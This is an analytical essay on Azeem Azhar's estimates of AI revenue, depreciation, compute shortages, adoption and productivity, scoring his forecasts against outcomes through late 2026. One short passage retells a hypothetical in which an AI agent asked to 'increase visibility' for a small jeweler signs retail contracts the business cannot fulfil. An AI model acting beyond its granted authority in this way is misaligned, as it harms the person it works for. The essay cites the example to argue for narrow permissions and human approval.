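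$$\text{run rate} = 12m, \qquad \text{trailing revenue} = m\left(1 + \frac{1}{g} + \dots + \frac{1}{g^{11}}\right).$$

Run rate and trailing revenue are equal when revenue isn't growing. Exponential View estimated that revenue was growing about 35% a quarter, or 10.5% a month, which makes the run rate about 1.6 times trailing revenue. This matches the ratio of the $175 billion run rate to the $110 billion in trailing revenue.

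The report's growth rate implies revenue of about $60 billion for calendar year 2025, as Azhar and Warren had estimated that September, and about $200 billion for 2026. *The State of the AI Economy*, a forum post for British investment professionals, treated the report's figures as calendar-year totals, summarizing them as $110 billion of revenue in 2025 and a path to $175 billion in 2026.

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and one of the industry's harshest critics, objects to annualized figures because they turn one good month into a year of sales that may never happen. Anthropic, for example, multiplies its revenue from the last 28 days by 13, according to Benedict Evans (2026), a technology analyst. Evans dismissed the stronger claim that the revenue is made up, since that would be securities fraud and the companies' stock market filings would soon contain audited figures. Exponential View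 publishes both annualized revenue and trailing revenue, which avoids Zitron's objection because it counts only sales already made.

Zitron also objects to counting the computing power that AI companies buy from cloud providers as demand for AI. Deduplication deals with this only when a customer's payment funds the purchase. If a start-up rents chips with its investors' money, the cloud company still makes a real sale, but the revenue lasts only as long as investors keep funding the start-up. In the first quarter of 2026, cloud companies and other hosts kept 82% of the deduplicated total, compared with 30% in the coding-app example. Much of the total must therefore come from customers who rent computing more directly, and some of them are probably spending venture capital.

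The economist Brad DeLong liked the report but had a similar worry. In *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, he compared the $30 billion that customers spent in the first quarter with the $81.6 billion that Nvidia received for chips. He called many of the payments within the sector "very funny money". He also didn't know whether customers found today's AI useful or were paying to be ready for something better.

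Epoch AI nevertheless adopted the estimate as its figure for the whole market. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compared it with the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had reached $105 billion by August. This suggests the two companies take more than half of the market. But they keep much less after paying for computing, and in Exponential View's accounts all model developers together keep only 11%. You and Bye also warned that Anthropic reports the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI reports only its share.

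### Does the revenue pay for the chips?

Comparing a year's revenue with a year's capital expenditure is a harsh test of AI spending, because a data center can earn money for many years. Accountants spread the cost over an asset's useful life as depreciation. Exponential View did the same, using six years for chips and 14 for buildings.

On this measure, AI revenue overtook depreciation in the last quarter of 2025. *AI sales start to justify data-center spending boom, report says* (Bloomberg News, 2026) reports revenue of $25 billion and depreciation of $21 billion for the next quarter. The $25 billion appears to be the hosts' 82% share of the $30 billion that DeLong cites. Azhar told Bloomberg that revenue "just about clears the depreciation hurdle", and thought a bigger surplus this early would mean companies had invested too little. The surplus still has to cover power, staff and interest.

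The result depends heavily on how long chips last. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against American housing before 2008, calls understated depreciation "one of the most common frauds of the modern era". Azhar and Warren had written that chips were useful for training the best models for perhaps three years but could do lighter work for longer.

Business Engineer gives enough numbers to test this. With six-year chips, hosting companies had 19% of their AI revenue left after depreciation, and with eight-year chips they would have had 36%. These figures imply that, at six years, chips use up about 68% of the revenue and buildings about 13%. If chips last $L$ years, total depreciation as a share of revenue is roughly

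$$0.13 + 0.68 \times \frac{6}{L}.$$

At four years this is 115%, so the surplus becomes a loss. The break-even point is about 4.7 years.

So far the market supports Azhar. Nvidia's H100, a chip in its fourth year, rented for $2.40 an hour on a one-year contract. That was up from $1.70 in mid-2025 and almost 80% of the rental price at launch. Amazon still had customers for six-year-old chips. But those prices reflect a shortage, and old chips could lose value quickly once there are enough new ones.

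### Too little compute?

Azhar thinks a shortage of compute is a greater danger than a bubble. Exponential View made this case in February 2026 in *Everyone's looking for a bubble. No one sees the stampede*, which begins with the best argument against its view. According to that argument, the world will need fewer data centers than it is building, because capital expenditure is growing faster than revenue, models are getting cheaper to run, and most companies use AI only as a chatbot.

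Azhar argues that companies planned data centers for chatbots just as customers were moving to agents. A chatbot's reply uses a few hundred tokens, while an agent that makes a plan, loads tools and starts other agents can use tens of thousands for a single question. Supply cannot keep up, because a data center takes 18 to 36 months to build and parts of Europe have a seven-to-ten-year wait for a grid connection. He reported that Microsoft was already rationing compute between its customers and its own products, and that Amazon had lost a $10 million contract because it could not guarantee capacity.

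Later evidence mostly supported his view. Google had limited Meta's use of its Gemini models in March, and Amazon raised the price of reserved chips by 20%, according to The AI Daily Brief's *How Big Is the AI Economy?* (2026). The price of renting an H100 at short notice had fallen 40% since May, but the research firm SemiAnalysis thought this was because serious buyers were moving to long contracts. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39%, and Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply, Exploding Topics reports.

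A shortage does not rule out a bubble, however. Companies order data centers while compute is scarce and receive them two or three years later, when other companies' orders also arrive. Azhar advises boards to secure capacity early because of the shortage, which makes sense for each company but would add to any oversupply if they all did it.

His argument also depends on customers continuing to buy much more as prices fall. Exponential View estimated that customers buy 12% to 18% more tokens when the price drops 10%. Spending then rises by 0.8% to 6.2% ($0.9 \times 1.12 = 1.008$ at the low end), so price cuts may barely increase revenue.

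### Growth without profit

Noah Smith, an economics writer who often cites Azhar, argued in *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About* (2025) that AI might work and spread very quickly without making a profit, a possibility the gauges could easily miss. DeLong, who reposted the article, thought that Google, Microsoft and the other giants would give away good-enough AI to stop a new rival from becoming too powerful, as Microsoft once gave away its browser to stop Netscape.

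None of the five gauges measures profit from AI. The closest, valuation heat, uses the earnings of the whole Nasdaq. Azhar and Warren did recognize the danger, writing that many railway companies went bust while businesses that used the tracks prospered. Azhar told Bloomberg that sophisticated customers were already switching to cheaper models for simple tasks, and that the leading laboratories would have to offer additional services to justify high prices. In October 2026 Smith compared AI with the railroads again, and he and Azhar discussed it the following month. When Smith published the recording, *Noah Smith and Azeem Azhar discuss the AI boom* (Smith and Azhar, 2026), he wrote that he did not think they had "reached any firm conclusions".

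Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and his co-author Ryan Cummings do think AI is a bubble. In July 2026 they worried that investors would lose patience before the spending paid off, especially as companies turned to debt. Analysts then expected Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to have about $4 billion of cash left between them in the third quarter after capital expenditure, compared with a quarterly average of $45 billion since the pandemic. Blakeley (2026) reports in *This is what a bubble looks like* that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had just warned that a bust in debt-funded AI investment could cause a credit crunch.

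Azhar's fifth gauge would register this late, because companies with $4 billion left over still cover all of their capital expenditure, and his warning level is 25%. *The State of the AI Economy* gives the risk more weight, noting that borrowing moves losses from the technology companies to outside lenders.

By October, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) had reported in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* that several independent estimates put the additional AI revenue companies need by 2030 to justify their spending at $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion a year. Reaching that from Exponential View's latest run rate would take growth of roughly 60% to 75% a year for four years. AI revenue is now growing several times faster than this, so the disagreement is largely about how soon growth will slow. Bernstein and Cummings accept that companies may eventually earn enough.

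### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares were already falling when the Democrats won the midterm elections, and the Nasdaq 100 then had its worst day since March 2020. In his note of 10 November, Azhar called this "a flight to quality, not a collapse", because customers were still spending more. He put AI revenue at $188 billion for the twelve months to October and the run rate at $345 billion, 4.2 times its level a year earlier. The run rate therefore grew by an average of about 43% a quarter ($4.2^{1/4} \approx 1.43$).

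He used that average to defend Anthropic, whose quarterly growth had dropped from 147% to 45%. He thought the company had merely fallen back in line with the market. But the 45% covers only Anthropic's latest quarter, while the market's 43% is an average over a whole year. The market may have been growing faster or slower than that by October.

The $345 billion figure also can't safely be compared with June's run rate of $175 billion to show that AI revenue had doubled. The June figure covered generative AI outside China, whereas the November passage refers only to "AI revenue". Working back from $345 billion at 43% a quarter gives about $214 billion for June, so either growth sped up sharply over the summer or Exponential View changed what it counted. It had apparently changed what it counted before, since early in the year Azhar gave revenue for December 2025 as $13.8 billion, but the June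 report's total for the next quarter works out at only $10 billion a month.

Azhar expected the Democrats to make data centers more expensive to build, which would favor the hyperscalers because they can best afford the higher costs. He thought an Anthropic stock market listing at a sensible price would steady the sector. He saw the neoclouds as the sector's weakest part, as he had 14 months earlier when he and Warren wrote about CoreWeave's debts.

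## How fast did it expect AI to spread, and what has happened?

When Azhar defended the AI boom in November 2026, he pointed out that companies were still increasing their spending on AI. Spending is only loosely connected to diffusion, the spread of a technology into regular use by people and organizations. Forecasts of diffusion often merge how many people have tried AI, how deeply firms use it and whether output per worker rises, though any of these can change without the others. For example, a company can buy a chatbot license for every employee and still produce no more than before.

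At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Azhar said that almost every chief executive he spoke with had integrated AI into their business in some way, according to GZERO Media's *Grown-up AI conversations are finally happening, says expert Azeem Azhar*. He was describing the present, so the remark can't count as a successful forecast. His sample was also unusual, since few people who run small firms go to Davos, and "in some way" could mean a trial in one office. Nearly three years later, only a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026.

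### Why people adopt AI faster than firms

A person can start using a chatbot on a phone in minutes, without asking anyone. Using one also takes less skill than it used to. Exponential View stopped updating its library of prompts for staff to copy because, as Azhar told Swedback, models are now good enough for their users to be "slightly incoherent".

Many employees therefore use AI before their employers do. *Ten things I'm thinking about AI*, an Exponential View essay from November 2025, describes them using it on their own devices and outside official workflows. The essay leaves open whether this speeds up or slows down adoption by firms. Staff who already know the tools could make an official rollout easier, but a manager who can't see the benefit has less reason to pay for one.

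In *AI is the third general purpose technology in a century*, an essay on his website from early 2026, Azhar argues that what models can do is no longer the main limit on adoption. He says firms must decide where to allow AI, learn when to trust it and redesign work around it. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told him that implementation follows "a staircase, not a curve".

The caution about permissions is reasonable. In *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, a *Newsweek* opinion piece, Voloshin (2026) imagines a small jewelry maker who asks an agent to "increase visibility". The agent follows the instruction by negotiating contracts with large retailers for more jewelry than the business can make, which leaves the owner in trouble. Voloshin recommends narrow permissions, measurable goals and human approval, all of which take time to set up.

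Redesigning the work takes longer still. In *Why AI isn't showing up on your bottom line*, Azhar and Warren (2026) compare it with the electrification of factories, drawing on a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David. Factories first used electricity for lighting, which made the floor safer and cleaner but left the work as it was. Azhar and Warren think ChatGPT began the same way, helping people write emails faster without changing how their firms operated.

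Factories then bought cheap power from central stations and used electric motors to turn their existing shafts and belts. In an arrangement called group drive, one motor ran a cluster of machines. This gave factories many of electricity's benefits with fewer motors and without the cost of changing their layout and equipment. Group drive was a sensible choice for each factory, which helps explain why the full change took so long. According to Azhar, productivity rose sharply only when manufacturers such as Henry Ford placed small motors along the production line and redesigned the factory around them.

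In the podcast version of *Why AI isn't showing up on your bottom line*, Azhar places most companies at the lightbulb stage, where they are adding licenses for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. He thinks only the last of his three stages, the "autonomous company", gives a firm a lasting advantage over competitors.

Azhar and Warren's best example is a technology executive with about a thousand engineers, nearly all of whom use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Each engineer produces more, but the organization doesn't improve in proportion. "One plus one plus one plus one equals one-and-a-half," she told Azhar. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, similarly found it hard to connect the extra activity to, say, 25% more useful features for customers.

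Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose writing code takes a share $s$ of the time needed to ship a feature, and AI makes that part $k$ times as fast. If nothing else changes, the firm's output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

If coding is 30% of the work, doubling its speed gives the firm only 18% more features. To get 25% more, engineers would have to write code three times as fast. Even instant coding would add no more than 43%, because someone still has to choose the features, review the code and test it.

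Redesign can also make productivity look worse for a while. Firms pay people to retrain, reorganize and write new procedures, which takes labor now but raises output only later. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls this the productivity J-curve. If a firm takes 10 of its 100 workers off production to redesign its processes, its output per worker initially falls by about 10%.

This explains well why there is a delay, but not how long it will last. Azhar's website essay claims that every general-purpose technology "looks overhyped in year three and transformative by year ten", but his own examples contradict this. By his account, electricity took 30 years to transform factories, and mainframe computers arrived in the 1960s but the productivity surge came in the 1990s. He says AI is compressing the timeline, which may be true because software spreads faster than motors, but that would make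 ten years his estimate for AI rather than a historical pattern.

### Scoring the forecasts

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd set a useful standard with *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored 18 months of AI forecasts that had given numbers and dates. Superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

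Five of Azhar's predictions, two of them made with Warren, are precise enough to check in something like the same way.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Employees will find ChatGPT so useful that they ignore security rules to use it | By late 2025, employees were often using AI on personal devices, outside official workflows | Right in direction |
| September 2025 | AI revenue of $100 billion in 2026, a deliberately conservative figure | Revenue passed this by the middle of the year | Right, but low |
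| September 2025 | AI capital expenditure of $800 billion a year by 2030 | About $680 billion in 2026 on a similar basis, or $848 billion on a broader one | Too slow |
| Early 2026 | Investment per dollar of AI revenue is "heading below 3x by mid-2026" | Between 3.1 and 4.8, depending on the calculation | Probably wrong |
| Early 2026 | In knowledge work, "coding restructures first" | Over 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with a quarter of all firms | Probably right, but easy |

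The forecast about security rules was a good one, because ChatGPT was only a year old and many employers were still deciding whether to allow it. But Azhar gave no number, the evidence that it came true is from Exponential View itself, and using a personal phone doesn't always break a rule. The coding forecast was much easier, since he could already report when he made it that Spotify's top developers had not written a line of code since December.

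The two forecasts from September 2025 were wrong in the same direction as most of those Todd examined. Underestimating investment probably also contributed to the error in the ratio forecast, because the ratio stays high if companies build faster than expected.

Three of the five forecasts are about money, and none gives the share of firms or workers that will use AI by a certain date, or how much more they will produce. Azhar has explained AI's spread in far more detail than he has predicted it. The June 2026 podcast ends with a forecast of adoption in 2029, which nobody can check yet. The "ten-year transformation" in his website essay would end around 2032, counting from ChatGPT's release, but nobody can judge that forecast unless he defines "transformative".

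Other predictions are too vague to score, because almost any outcome would fit them. In January 2025, the host of SuperDataScience's *Exponential Views on AI and Humanity's Greatest Challenges, with Azeem Azhar* said Azhar would explain why there is "no solid ground in the future of work". Two months later, the Microsoft WorkLab podcast's *Azeem Azhar on how AI agents are transforming work* (2025) promised to show how agents would "fundamentally change the way we work".

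### Who uses AI, and how much

AI's spread looks most impressive when measured by the number of users. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 100 million in 2023. But someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a week counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day.

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. About three in ten of those who used AI at work therefore did so every day.

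The Census Bureau's figure of a quarter is lower largely because it counts businesses, most of which are small. If an economy had nine firms with ten workers each and one firm with 910, and the only AI users were half of the large firm's staff, the adoption rate would be 10% of firms but about 46% of workers. Neither rate is a better measure of adoption in general.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Surveys of firms can miss the informal use that Azhar predicted in 2023, because an owner who reports that the business doesn't use AI may not know that employees use it on their phones. Surveys of workers can overstate how much firms have changed, because an employee who uses AI to tidy up an email may tell Gallup about it even though the firm has changed nothing.

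Federal Reserve economists reached a similar view of how deeply firms use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms were not using it very intensively, if at all. They completed most of their analysis in June.

Azhar's evidence comes mainly from large companies. He reports in an essay on his website that the share of S&P 500 companies giving specific figures for AI efficiency on earnings calls rose from 1.9% to 13.2% in under two years. Bank of America credited coding tools with a 30% cut in development time, equivalent to 2,000 full-time engineers. BNY Mellon had over a hundred "digital employees" and had cut the cost of each custody trade by 5%. Specific figures are better evidence than vague promises, but companies choose which ones to give investors,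 and about 87% gave none.

Spending by the heaviest users shows a similar pattern. Azhar and Warren write that about a dozen of Anthropic's customers spent more than $1 million a year on Claude in 2024, and more than 1,000 did by May 2026. The average corporate customer had increased its spending fivefold in a year. These firms have clearly gone well past a trial, but their spending doesn't measure what they get out of AI.

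### Are workers more productive?

People say AI has helped them personally far more often than they say it has helped their company's profits. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, as Voloshin reports, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed to their company's operating profit. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* describes the 37% as flat. Azhar and Warren cite a finding that 27% of executives say AI has met their expectations for return on investment. That is a harder test than contributing something to profit, and it depends on how much the executives expected.

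The difference between 80% and 37% is consistent with the calculation about the thousand engineers, but a simpler explanation could be that people overestimate how much time AI saves them. Even a real saving may not raise profit if employees use the time for something else or competition forces the firm to lower its prices.

AI has had little visible effect on national statistics so far. Carollo and colleagues found that its effect on aggregate productivity appeared small. They attributed the recent pickup in American productivity growth mostly to factors that predated the spread of generative AI. Building data centers may also have added little to GDP. According to Rosa Del Mar's news digest *Reliability Limits And Quality Controls* (2026), Azhar reported in February that Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, thought AI investment had added basically zero to American GDP in 2025.

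These weak numbers don't settle whether Azhar is right. The J-curve predicts them for the early years of an important technology, but an unimportant technology would produce them too. Azhar and Warren quote Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and say he was right for a few years and then wrong. The Federal Reserve economists lean toward Azhar's side. They think AI is likely to have large and persistent effects on productivity, though they are uncertain about the size and timing.

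Comparing firms would be a better test than waiting for national figures. If Azhar is right, companies that reorganize their work around AI should outperform similar companies that only buy licenses. If the reorganized firms do no better after several years, the electrification analogy will be much harder to defend.

His view of employment has held up better so far. He predicted "not mass unemployment" but "mass reorganisation", in which people move from doing tasks to directing AI systems that do them. Carollo and colleagues found small, mixed effects on the labor market, with some impact on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, which is consistent with his prediction that there would not be mass unemployment. They also thought most of the transition was still to come, so it is too early to tell whether the reorganisation he predicted will happen, or to rule out larger job losses.

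Azhar cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that AI tools increased both productivity and the amount of work people voluntarily took on. If employees produce more partly because they work longer, output per worker overstates the improvement, and output per hour is the fairer measure.

### What AI does to the people who use it

Azhar has also worried publicly about AI's effects on thinking, creativity and reading. Issue 576 of the newsletter discusses whether AI is making people dumb. In February 2026, according to Rosa Del Mar, he was unsure whether delegating so much to agents would erode his judgment. To avoid relying on poor output, he was adding "deterministic" reasoning checks, which follow fixed rules and so give the same result every time.

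Language models can do subtler harm than giving a wrong answer. He used one to build a thesaurus that read a writer's paragraph, suggested alternatives for a word and explained how each differed in meaning. He found that it interrupted the writer's thinking, and the team stopped using it.

Azhar has some reason for concern. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) discuss evidence in *Is AI making us stupid?* that handing mental work to AI can keep people from learning skills and make existing ones decay. They stress that the risk depends on how people use AI, and consider whether basic cognitive abilities might be more resilient than particular skills. Azhar learned to research and write long before ChatGPT, so decay is his main risk. A graduate who starts work with an agent may never learn those skills, and would then be poorly prepared to check the agent's work.

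His other reservation is about money. In November 2026 he wrote an essay for the *New York Times* on who will pay for the boom if it doesn't end in a crash. Consumers are already paying some of the cost. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centers had raised the price of goods such as memory chips, and that software prices had risen too, perhaps partly because of new AI features. Together these increases raised headline inflation.
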